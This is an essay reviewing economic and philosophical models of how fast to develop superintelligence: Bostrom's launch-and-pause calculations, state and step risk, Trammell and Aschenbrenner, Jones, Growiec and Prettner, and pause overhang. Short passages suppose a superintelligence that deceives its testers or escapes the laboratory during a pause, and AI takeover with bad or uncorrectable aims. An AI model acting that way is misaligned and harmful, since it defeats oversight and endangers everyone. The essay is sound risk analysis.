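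| Risk now | Best launch date if the capability arrives in year 10 | Best launch date if people can build it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.1 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 11.3 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 11.3 | 7.2 |
| 95% | 11.3 | 10.0 |

If the risk is 50%, people would ideally build the system today, pause for 1.3 years and launch. By hurrying, they lose ten years of earlier research, so the risk at launch is about 26%, compared with 16% if they had taken their time. On Bostrom's assumptions, ten years of deaths and of waiting for a better life are worse than the extra ten percentage points of risk.

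Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years keep appearing because Bostrom assumes that progress slows down at those points, so the lengths are not findings. The more general lesson, to pause when researchers are learning fastest, is plausible whatever the exact dates.

The advice is to hurry and then pause just before the better world arrives, and the pause is meant to get the woman of fifty there alive. The conclusion of the self-defeat argument is also to hurry and then slow down, but there she would slow down after the better world arrives, because she wants to linger in it.

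#### Can anybody stop?

The plan works only if people can pause once they have the capability, which is when they have most to gain from using it. If they hurry and then cannot pause, perhaps because a competitor is about to launch, they launch at a risk of 50%. If they had taken the full ten years, the risk would have been 30% even without a pause. Anyone who doubts that the pause will happen therefore has much less reason to hurry. The model also assumes that nothing can go badly wrong before the launch, but a superintelligence that deceived its testers or escaped from the laboratory could cause the catastrophe during the pause.

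Bostrom considers who might carry out a pause. A leading company could use its lead for safety work, which would require no new laws and would end automatically when a rival caught up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, enough for only the shortest pauses. A government could impose a longer pause, but it might exempt the military and so push the work into secret programmes. An international ban could cover everyone, but it might become permanent or require oppressive enforcement. Pausing too early could also make people less willing to pause again when it matters. For reasons like these, he says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

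He also explains how a short pause could go on forever. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may keep thinking "not yet" at the edge. The people in charge might keep extending the pause in the same way, especially if they are always healthy and middle-aged and so have little to lose by waiting a few more years.

One remedy is to base the launch date on test results. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. In a scenario where the capability is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and leaves the risk slightly higher. People do better on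 average in both cases, because the launch can come early when the tests go well and later when they go badly. But testing helps only if whoever is in charge is willing to act on bad results.

### If a cure for ageing comes first

The woman of fifty needs a cure for ageing, and superintelligence is only one way to get it. If she could get it another way, she would have far less reason to accept the danger of superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait fifty years for safer AI and lose fewer lives than they would by waiting ten years today.

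The effect is large in some scenarios. If somebody already had the capability and the risk were 80%, the best pause would be 6.3 years. If medicine had already lowered death rates to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 years for people who discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%.

Forum critics complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though the case for hurrying depends on it. Some added that people could have their brains preserved after death in the hope that later technology would revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but he pointed out that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up to be preserved. He also hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the medicine. If it can, then differential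 technological development is a better answer to the 170,000 daily deaths than a general speed-up, because fewer people would die while waiting for everything else.

### Who should want to hurry

The best launch date varies widely between people. A healthy woman of fifty in a rich country has roughly a 95% chance of reaching sixty, so she can reasonably wait ten years for a safer launch. A woman of ninety would probably die before it happened. People who are ill, poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain, so Bostrom concludes they should usually prefer an earlier launch.

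Many ethicists think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. If they are right, the best date for society is also earlier. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are young, so giving their interests more weight does not favor a later date.

On one view, the young should have priority instead, because someone who dies at twenty has missed most of a normal life, while someone who has reached seventy has had one and gains little from further years. The best launch date would then be considerably later, because the young could lose years that matter. Bostrom thinks people find this convincing mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence, which the cure is supposed to remove. Even now, old people value their time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80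 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year in exchange for excellent health.

He is probably right about the cup. But favouring the worst off, as he argues we should, would still mean that healthy children share a risk worth taking mainly for other people's benefit. He thinks family concerns roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

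### Barnett's case for acceleration

In 2026 Matthew Barnett, one of the three Mechanize writers who think the course of technology is largely fixed, went further than Bostrom by arguing that the benefits to people alive today justify speeding up AI. He thinks it is wrong to give billions of actual people almost no weight compared with guesses about what might happen millions of years from now.

Barnett also disputes the usual impersonal argument for delay, in which an AI takeover is like an asteroid that kills everyone and leaves the universe empty. After a takeover, the AIs would remain and could build a civilisation and settle other planets. Barnett thinks replacing humanity in this way is different from the universe losing all its future value.

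The distinction is a good one, but it supports speed less than it first seems to. Suppose the AIs' civilisation would be 90% as valuable as the one people would have built. Over a billion years, the missing 10% would still far exceed the value lost through any realistic delay. The impersonal case for caution disappears only if we have no reason to expect a human future to be better than one run by whichever AIs had seized power. That is a strong claim about machines that might not be conscious, or might have no goals that we would recognise as good. One forum reader imagined them turning this part of the universe into "a horrible scar". On the person-affecting view, replacement doesn't make up for the loss, because the people alive today would still be dead.

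Barnett's case is therefore strongest when it considers only people who are alive now. But that version shares the main weakness of Bostrom's models, which assume that nobody cares what happens after they die.

### Do future people count?

Häggström was shocked that Bostrom left out future generations, since Bostrom's earlier work helped make them central to the debate about extinction. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a *motte-and-bailey*, where someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one under attack. The bold claim is that we should rush towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that rushing would follow from a view Bostrom does not necessarily hold.

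Bostrom replied to similar complaints on the forum that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He said it may be one part of a better view, and that if ethics is complicated, it helps to study one part at a time. This is a fair defence of the method, but he admitted that people might well quote the paper carelessly, and its wording makes that easy. It states the comparison with surgery without an "if". The claim that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon is "plausible" in the forum version but "clear" in the version on Bostrom's website.

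Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to the person-affecting view itself. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might not have survived. He compared it to the view of someone who would kill anybody in the way of a goal. Another participant called this unfair, because many people hold person-affecting views out of altruism and think helping people who already exist is more urgent than creating more happy people.

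The two sides also disagreed about what ordinary people want. One participant argued that falling birth rates and weak climate policy show that people care little about the distant future, and cited a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Habryka pointed to rules requiring nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on the present population than on such measures. But as Habryka said, caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

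Even a little concern for future generations changes the results a great deal. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all of them. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and research removes 10% of what remains each year, those people could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

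The same reader also based an argument on a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. The now-or-never model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second deal monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first one worse, since it probably leaves nobody to continue the human race. Bostrom replied that there may be a moral difference between setting out to kill people and allowing technology to advance, and that the second deal also leaves survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. These points help explain why the second deal is so repellent, but they don't make the first one attractive.

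### Is a long life what people want?

Häggström also objects that the models count wellbeing and ignore most of what people prefer. He doubts that an average person would accept a 20% or even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and he expects that they would find the question absurd. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people would accept the gamble if they thought about it properly, and especially bad when the gift comes with a 95% chance of killing everyone.

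Kulveit made a similar point on the forum, writing that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom accepted that people have such wishes. He thought that AI could help with the last one by explaining things better, and noted that most devices are already a mystery to most of their users. But even with better explanations, people would still need years to learn how to live in a new world. The wish that the world not end is even harder for him to set aside, because people alive now have it, so even a person-affecting view has a reason to count it.

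Others objected that death is the worst possible outcome in the models, although a small group could also use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently. Someone replied that rulers with better machines would have no economic use for human servants. But many rulers in history have enjoyed dominance for its own sake, and a person trapped under one for 1,400 years might wish for a shorter life.

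### Who consents to the operation?

A heart patient decides whether to have surgery, but a few companies or governments would decide for everyone whether to risk building superintelligence. Häggström notes that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and finds this "shockingly elitist". He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a total ban, so he asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

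Bostrom told Kulveit that the analysis is meant to inform a choice, whoever ought to make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds without taking the decision away from the patient. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is far from perfectly legitimate, so it is useful to know which outcome to push for. Someone who favors speed could add that a delay needs consent too, because the people who will die during it have not agreed to wait.

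Because of this, a majority in favour of waiting would still owe something to the dying, such as far more money for research on ageing. But launching is harder to undo than waiting, because if it goes wrong, nobody is left to change anything. People who wait can still launch later, although those who die in the meantime lose their chance.

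## Whether faster progress makes survival more or less likely

People who wait to launch a superintelligence can still launch it later, as long as nothing else destroys them first. Nuclear weapons already exist, and each year people live with them adds to the risk of war. Faster progress might get people past such dangers sooner, but it might also make them careless about new ones.

### State risk and step risk

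Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger in 2014. *State risk* grows the longer people stay at a stage, like the danger of camping below an unstable cliff. *Step risk* comes from moving to a new stage, however long the move takes, like the danger of fording a river to get away from the cliff. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) counts asteroids and nuclear war as state risks and the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk.

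The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe strikes people who have survived so far. Adding up the hazards of every stage and step gives the total for a whole history:

total hazard = (s₁/p₁ + s₂/p₂ + … + sₙ/pₙ) + (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

where s is the yearly hazard at a stage, p is the pace there in stages per year, and k is the hazard of the step out of it. The chance of surviving it all is e^(−total hazard).

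The first bracket has the same form as the formula for lived value, with danger in place of quality. Slowness therefore lengthens people's exposure to a stage's dangers just as it lengthens their enjoyment of its goods. If the woman of fifty gets another fifty years in the world after the cure, she also spends those years exposed to whatever could destroy that world. Even a complete halt leaves this part of the danger in place. In the model of AI development in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause stops the step hazard while the state hazard continues.

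Suppose a dangerous stage has a hazard of 1% a year and lasts 100 years at the normal pace, and the step out of it carries a 10% risk:

| | Normal pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|
| Years at the stage | 100 | 50 |
| Chance of surviving the stage | 37% | 61% |
| Chance of surviving the stage and the step | 33% | 55% |

Faster progress clearly makes survival more likely here if the step is equally risky at either pace. If going faster makes the step riskier, it still improves the chance of survival until that risk reaches about 45%, when the chance of surviving both falls back to 33%.

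That large margin for carelessness depends on the yearly hazard. If the hazard were 0.1% a year instead of 1%, people would have a 90% chance of surviving the stage at the normal pace and a 95% chance at double pace. Doubling the pace would then stop improving their overall odds once it raised the risk of the step from 10% to about 14%. Two people who agree about how dangerous the next invention is may therefore disagree about speed only because they disagree about how dangerous the present is.

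Faster progress makes humanity more likely to reach the next stage, but it also shortens the time people can expect to spend in the current one. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, they can expect 63 years in the stage at the normal pace and only 39 at double pace, allowing for the chance that a catastrophe cuts it short. If this is the world the woman wants, she loses 24 expected years by hurrying through it. Slowing down can't raise her expected time above 100 years, because at that risk a catastrophe comes after 100 years on average, however slowly people progress.

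### When standing still is fatal

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make the most detailed case that faster progress makes survival more likely. Their simplest model contains only state risk. Technology advances without end along a fixed path, and the hazard, which is always above zero, depends only on how far technology has advanced. They leave out natural catastrophes, whose yearly hazard one estimate puts below one in 870,000.

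Under these assumptions, faster progress never lowers the chance of surviving for good. If the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough, the total hazard over time is finite, and speeding up reduces it because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. Otherwise, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain, so speeding up can't make it more likely.

Permanent stagnation makes long-term survival unlikely because it keeps the annual risk of catastrophe at its present level. If that risk is 0.1%, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 10,000. Going back to a safer time wouldn't help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its state in 1924, when the risk was perhaps much lower. People would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if they kept going back, one of those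 standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

In the model, stopping forever is fatal, but hardly anyone who proposes a pause wants to stop forever. At 0.1% a year, a ten-year pause adds about one percentage point of risk, which is worthwhile if people use the time to make a later step two points safer. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay in a business newsletter, therefore goes too far when it treats the model's result as an argument against pauses in general and concludes that people should outrun risk instead of waiting for it to pass.

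If a catastrophe is certain to happen, speeding up progress can't prevent it but can bring it forward, which matters a great deal to anyone who would otherwise have died of old age first. Ord's endogenous end is the extreme case, in which humanity reaches a certain stage and nobody survives.

### Getting rich enough to be careful

Nothing in the simple model suggests that later stages will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides each year how much of society's potential consumption to give up for safety. The planner needn't care much about the distant future, and in their illustration discounts it at 2% a year.

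In this model, new technology makes the world more dangerous if people use it fully. Doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, while halving consumption relative to its potential cuts the hazard to a quarter. Early on, people are poor and the planner gives up no consumption, so the hazard rises. Later, when people are richer and extra consumption adds little to their lives, the planner gives up more and more consumption to protect what they have, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a *Kuznets curve*, and some of them expect pollution to rise and fall the same way as countries get richer.

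The illustration starts in 1949 and sets today's risk of catastrophe at about 0.1% a year. The annual risk rises for about another 25 years, to just under 0.2%, and then declines. From today, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving for good. A sudden leap forward of ten years raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, but it also raises the risk of catastrophe over the next ten years from about 1.1% to 1.35%, because people alive now would spend those years at a more dangerous stage.

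Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the peak date partly to make the graph clear, so neither the 25 years nor the 65% is a forecast. The long-run rates are more informative. With their formulas and the same inputs, an optimal planner eventually holds consumption growth to 0.8% a year, although technology would allow 2%. Even then, the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

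The decline also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, but when γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that humanity can survive for good only if γ is above 1. Otherwise people keep finding more consumption worth the danger even as they get richer, and a catastrophe eventually happens.

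*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reviews some evidence that people become more careful as they get richer. The share of research spending that goes to health has risen, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But these measures mostly protect people from dangers that kill a few at a time, and firms or voters can see the results. Ord estimated that the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this estimate leaves out a lot, such as the consumption people forgo because of regulation.

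Aschenbrenner posted an early version of the model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, under the name leopold (2019). Carl Shulman, who works on existential risk, objected that governments take dangerous gambles mainly because of rivalry, not because their citizens consume too little. A country that fears its neighbour may build a dangerous weapon however rich it is. According to the forum post *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the early model tied danger to consumption, whereas the worst dangers probably come from technology. The later model fixes this by tying danger directly to technology, but it doesn't answer Shulman's objection because it assumes a single planner with no rivals.

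### When speed makes the step worse

State risk always favours speed in these models, so only the risk from the steps can favour slowness. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard depend on the pace raised to the power ζ. Doubling the pace multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time people are exposed to it, so the hazard of each step changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1).

If ζ is 1, the pace of progress doesn't change the risk of each step. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys whoever invents it. Drawing faster doesn't change how many black balls there are. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace doubles the hazard of a step, so a 10% risk becomes 19%. In the example with a hazard of 1% a year, doubling the pace is worthwhile until ζ reaches about 3.5.

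In a revised version of the paper, published in December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In a passage that 2PM quotes, they add that this rate may be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but is positive as long as there is any state risk.

A positive rate can still be much slower than the present one, as the example shows. If ζ is 2, then at a pace of p times normal

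total hazard = S/p + K × p, which is lowest when p = √(S/K)

where S is the state hazard of the whole stage at the normal pace and K is the hazard of the step at that pace. A 10% risk at the step gives a K of about 0.105, and the results are:

| Yearly hazard at the stage | Safest pace | Chance of survival at normal pace | Chance of survival at safest pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1 times normal | 33% | 52% |
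| 0.1% | about normal | 81% | 81% |
| 0.01% | 0.3 times normal | 89% | 94% |

So the revised paper's conclusion is compatible with wanting to slow down by two-thirds, if the present is safe enough.

Good policy can make faster progress less dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once people are already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration can reduce the total danger even when ζ is well above 1. Faster progress leads the planner to take more precautions, and in their model each precaution covers every experiment under way. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works like this, since it costs the same however many laboratories are operating, but protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model exaggerates the savings from sharing precautions, and that in other plausible models acceleration would probably increase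 the risk.

Delaying a new technology may also make it safer by giving people time to learn how to handle it. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of work on aligning AI with human aims would lower this by about one percentage point. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if all other existential risks add up to less than 1% a year. Natural risks are far below that, at about one in 10,000 per century, so the comparison depends on human-made ones. At the 0.1% a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, waiting a year would remove ten times as much risk as it added. But if research lowered the risk from AI by only 0.05 percentage points a year, waiting would add more risk than it removed.

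### Progress that is out of balance

All these results assume that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give one example where it doesn't, and faster progress makes survival less likely. Technology makes the world more dangerous, while policies and protective tools make it safer but improve with calendar time, however fast technology grows. If technology grows with the square root of time, the total hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving for good. If technology grows with time to the power 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance is zero.

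Clancy describes a realistic case in which a philanthropist makes biology more productive, bringing forward the day when a terrorist can design a deadly virus. AI companies are developing tools that could detect and stop such viruses, but the philanthropist's money doesn't speed up their work. The attack becomes possible before the defence exists, and many people die who would have lived if biology had advanced more slowly.

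In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that people could avoid such problems by holding back the harmful technologies, because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related. He thought secrecy could keep military science apart from open science for perhaps five years, and that any separation of useful from harmful subjects would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable now if AI is about to transform the world.

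Policy can also fail to keep up. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh suggested that modern economies may be systematically better at creating dangerous capabilities than at building the safeguards to control them. If Leigh is right, the least realistic part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is the planner who grows more careful as wealth rises. They argue that a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting for slower growth to be safer overall. They also say their results are no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since regulation is one of the main reasons the hazard falls in their model.

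### How much danger is growth worth?

Even if growth makes a catastrophe more likely, people might accept some danger in exchange for a better life. Jones (2023) calculates how much danger they would accept in *The A.I. Dilemma*. The model assumes that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year instead of the usual 2%, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. People choose how long to run the AI before switching it off, after which the risk disappears.

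They should keep going until a year of life is worth more than the gain from running the risk again. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, people should stop when that multiple reaches ten. How soon this happens depends on γ:

| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction accepted |
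|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people shouldn't start the AI at all, whichever of these values γ takes.

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth isn't worth a large risk of death. In Jones's figures for γ = 2, an average American's wellbeing is 6 units and can never rise above 7, so infinite consumption justifies at most a one-in-seven risk of death. Poor people have more to gain. Someone with half the average American's consumption would run the AI for more than five years at a yearly risk of 2%, accepting a total risk of about 10%, while the average American would not run it at all. A single worldwide decision would therefore either expose rich people to a danger they would reject or keep poor people in poverty.

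Jones finds one important exception, which is when AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives. People may then reasonably accept large risks even when γ is high, because they are accepting a risk of death in return for a chance of longer life. Bostrom's calculations for superintelligence depend on the same trade-off.

Jones's model is about how far to go with a dangerous technology, and is little help in deciding how fast to go. It assumes that each unit of growth carries the same danger however quickly people achieve it, which is the case where ζ is 1. It also assumes that stopping is perfectly safe. Much of the economics on the subject makes this second assumption, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to it because the world would still have nuclear weapons if it switched off its AI.

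Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, drop a different assumption, that people who survive the arrival of advanced AI have nothing more to fear from it. They consider an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. It arrives with probability p₁, takes over the important decisions with probability p₂, and then has aims incompatible with human flourishing with probability p₃. If its aims are good at first, they may still turn out to be wrong later, and p₄ is the probability that nobody can correct them. The chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment is

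p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

They attach invented probabilities to several well-known outlooks. Three of these give similar chances of doom but very different chances of the best outcome, in which an AI with lasting good aims runs a fast-growing economy:

| Outlook | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Doom | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
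| AI is certain, but people probably keep control | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| AI probably takes over, but is probably good | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 65% |

Delayed failure makes safety harder to achieve. In the coin-toss case, halving the chance that the AI starts with bad aims lowers the chance of doom only from 19% to 16%, because half of the AIs that start well still go wrong later.

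Growiec and Prettner conclude that at realistic levels of γ, society should be willing to pay a great deal to reduce these risks, and that if it can't remove them, it may do better not to build such an AI. Like Jones, they find that a planner accepts large risks only when wellbeing can grow without limit, and even then would pay a lot for safety. Their probabilities don't change with the pace of development, so their results support spending on safety more strongly than they support any particular speed. A delay helps only if people use it to reduce p₃ or p₄.

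### Engineered viruses and the value of science

Clancy asks the same question about science as a whole, with engineered viruses as the danger. Clancy estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Much of the benefit comes from better health and higher incomes long afterwards. But faster science also brings forward a "time of perils", when many more people can make deadly viruses.

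If these viruses could never end civilisation, science would be worth speeding up unless the new dangers killed more than about 0.15% of people each year, or roughly 12 million at today's population. The forecasts Clancy uses are well below that. They come from a tournament in which about 170 people debated each other and revised their answers. Half were experts and half were *superforecasters*, people with a good record on short-term predictions.

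Accounting for the risk of extinction changes the result. Clancy infers from the tournament answers that the experts expect a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters do. In one version of the model, the experts' figures imply that people shouldn't speed up science if they value humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Anyone who gives full weight to future generations values it at far more than that. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more for the danger to outweigh the benefits. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the two groups still disagreed after long discussion, which suggests that more argument alone won't settle the matter.

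Clancy also considers that science might eventually end the time of perils, for example through better vaccines and detection. People might then want to speed up science to get through that period sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner later developed a general theory of this idea. Clancy left AI out because most of its progress comes from companies rather than universities, but Growiec and Prettner have since made it central to their analysis.

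### Would slower economic growth make AI safer?

Yudkowsky had argued years before these models that slower economic growth would improve the chances of safe AI. A comment on Aschenbrenner's draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, restates the reasoning. Research on powerful but unsafe AI is easy to divide among many people and gains a lot from more computing power. Research on making AI safe depends more on a few difficult ideas that build on one another. A richer world can hire more people and buy more computers, so growth speeds up the unsafe research more than the safety research.

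Suppose, for illustration, that unsafe AI is fifty years away, and faster growth doubles the number of researchers working on unsafe AI and on safety. The work on unsafe AI goes twice as fast, so unsafe AI arrives in twenty-five years. If doubling the number of safety researchers makes safety research only 1.4 times as fast, they complete thirty-five years' worth of work by then, instead of the fifty they would have completed without the faster growth.

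Christiano replied that many other things don't speed up with the economy, and some of them, such as wars, are bad. If a major war happens every fifty years on average, reaching advanced AI in twenty-five years instead of fifty halves the expected number of wars before then, and a government at war is more likely to take risks with AI. People also don't age faster when the economy grows faster, so if schools become more efficient, each person learns more in a lifetime. Better-educated people may make better decisions about whether to build a dangerous system. Christiano expected most such effects to be good, because people are generally trying to improve things.

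Yudkowsky was not persuaded that faster growth would give anyone better judgement about whether to run a dangerous AI. That decision comes at a particular level of scientific development, and a faster-growing world reaches that level after fewer years of thought. But he came to doubt that the conclusion was obvious. He suggested comparing the world of 2013 with one that had become equally wealthy by 2003, which is much harder than comparing a rich world with a poor one.

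The disagreement is about which matter more among the things that growth doesn't speed up. Careful thought and wars both happen at their own pace, so faster growth means less of each before people can build advanced AI. Yudkowsky also expected a single AI to improve itself very rapidly, which would make the quality of a few safety ideas decisive. Christiano thought this unlikely and therefore gave more weight to how competently society as a whole would respond. Neither estimated the size of these effects, and the disagreement can't be settled without such estimates.

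### The missing measurements

All the economic models treat a catastrophe as final and add up the chances of one. Their conclusions about speed differ mainly because similar calculations use different numbers, and nobody has measured the most important ones.

The present yearly hazard is one of them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take theirs from an often-cited figure, and Jones describes the 1% and 2% in his model as "completely made up". The fact that people survived the 75 years after 1949 is only weak evidence for a hazard of 0.1% a year rather than 1%. They would have had a 93% chance of surviving at 0.1%, but still a 47% chance at 1%. The evidence is weaker still because nobody would be around to notice if they had not survived. Yet in the worked example, haste may raise the risk of the next step to 14% if the yearly hazard is 0.1%, and to 45% if it is 1%.

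Nobody knows how much the danger of a step rises when progress is faster, or how the total danger divides between steps and stages. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that steps and stages contribute equally to the danger from rapid AI development. The benefit of waiting is just as uncertain, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Researchers can try to measure this before a catastrophe by testing whether their methods work on the AI systems they already have.

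## When slower AI development is worth most

The more today's AI systems resemble the dangerous ones, the more researchers can learn from such tests. A month of delay may therefore improve safety more at some points in AI development than at others. The timing matters to anyone who can get only a year or two of delay in total.

### Time now and time later

In 2023, Christiano argued that time is worth much more when AI is close to dangerous capability than long before, and guessed that most safety work under way that year was worth less than a tenth as much as work done at that later stage. By then, tests are more informative, and more people work on safety because the danger looks real. The forum post *Slowing AI* adds that a company can spend extra to make a dangerous system safe only once it has one.

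Christiano also expects faster progress now to mean slower progress later. Making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because investment, better chips and the training of new researchers all take time. The world then loses a year now and gets half a year back near the end. If late years are worth twice as much as early ones, it breaks even. In general, if a fraction c of the lost year comes back and a late year is worth v early ones, then, measured in early years,

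value of slowing down by a year now = 1 − c × v

When c is a half, slowing down now does harm if late years are worth more than twice as much as early ones. Christiano nevertheless thought in 2023 that faster progress was doing harm, though less than people assumed. He thought it had probably done good until about 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3.

Nobody knows what c is. A researcher in the same discussion had looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found no sign that a large advance slowed later progress, which would put c near zero. But there was little data, and the work was unfinished.

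Slowing down now doesn't always use up the chance to slow down later. *Slowing AI* points out that a law that slows AI today makes a similar law more likely in future. The main exception is a leading company's head start, because a company that uses up its lead by waiting today won't have that lead next year. A ban on very large training runs would shrink the lead, since smaller companies could keep catching up, whereas more expensive chips would slow everyone about equally.

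### Computing power that piles up during a pause

Some people conclude that nobody should pause until dangerous AI is very close. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this idea among the common objections to slowing AI.

A related objection is that available computing power grows during a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates this with a hypothetical worldwide five-year ban on improving AI. Chipmakers keep improving their chips during the ban, so when it ends, companies can immediately train systems with far more computing power than before. AI then improves extremely fast, perhaps in a single jump.

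How much harm this does depends on a question that AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises, which is whether progress resumes at its old rate or catches up to where it would have been. Suppose dangerous AI is six years away, and governments pause development for two years, starting a year from now:

| | Dangerous AI arrives | Years of further development before it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | year 6 | 5 |
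| Pause, then the old rate | year 8 | 5 |
| Pause, then full catch-up | year 6 | 3 |

If AI development fully catches up after the pause, the pause adds two years at today's level of AI and removes two years from the later period, when AI is closer to being dangerous. If Christiano is right about late years, the two years lost are worth more than the two gained.

AI development is unlikely to catch up fully after a thorough pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would also reduce investment in chip design, factories and research, and that fewer people would enter the field. Many of the missing steps have to happen one after another, so companies couldn't make up for them all at once. This argument is weaker if the pause covers only the largest training runs, because companies would still buy chips to serve their customers and researchers would still find more efficient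 methods.

AI Impacts found no good example of such a burst in any other technology. That is only mildly reassuring, because governments have rarely halted a technology while its main input kept getting cheaper.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

A regulator has to set a pace without knowing how dangerous the technology is. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish *learning by doing*, where people scale a technology up and see what happens, from *learning by waiting*, where they learn more about it at its present scale as time passes, for example when a side effect takes years to appear. Scaling up is risky because, in the model, nobody can scale the technology back down, but waiting postpones any benefits.

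Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next step up in scale has a 60% chance of being safe. For the next ten years, society gains 10 units a year if it is safe and loses 10 a year if it isn't. Taking the step now is worth 20 units on average. If society waits a year and learns whether the step is safe, it takes the step only if it is, which is worth 54 on average. If it waits and learns nothing, the step is worth 18. Waiting is therefore better if it has more than about a 6% chance of revealing whether the step is safe. But if people can find out only by taking the step, waiting lowers the average value by 2 units.

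The company that decides may know more than the regulator. It may also be keener to gamble, because it keeps much of the gain while other people suffer much of the harm. Suppose the company gains 10 a year if the step is safe but loses only 5 if it isn't:

| Company's private estimate that the step is safe | Society's average gain per year | Company's average gain per year | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
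| 60% | 2 | 4 | goes ahead |
| 40% | −2 | 1 | goes ahead |
| 20% | −6 | −2 | holds back |

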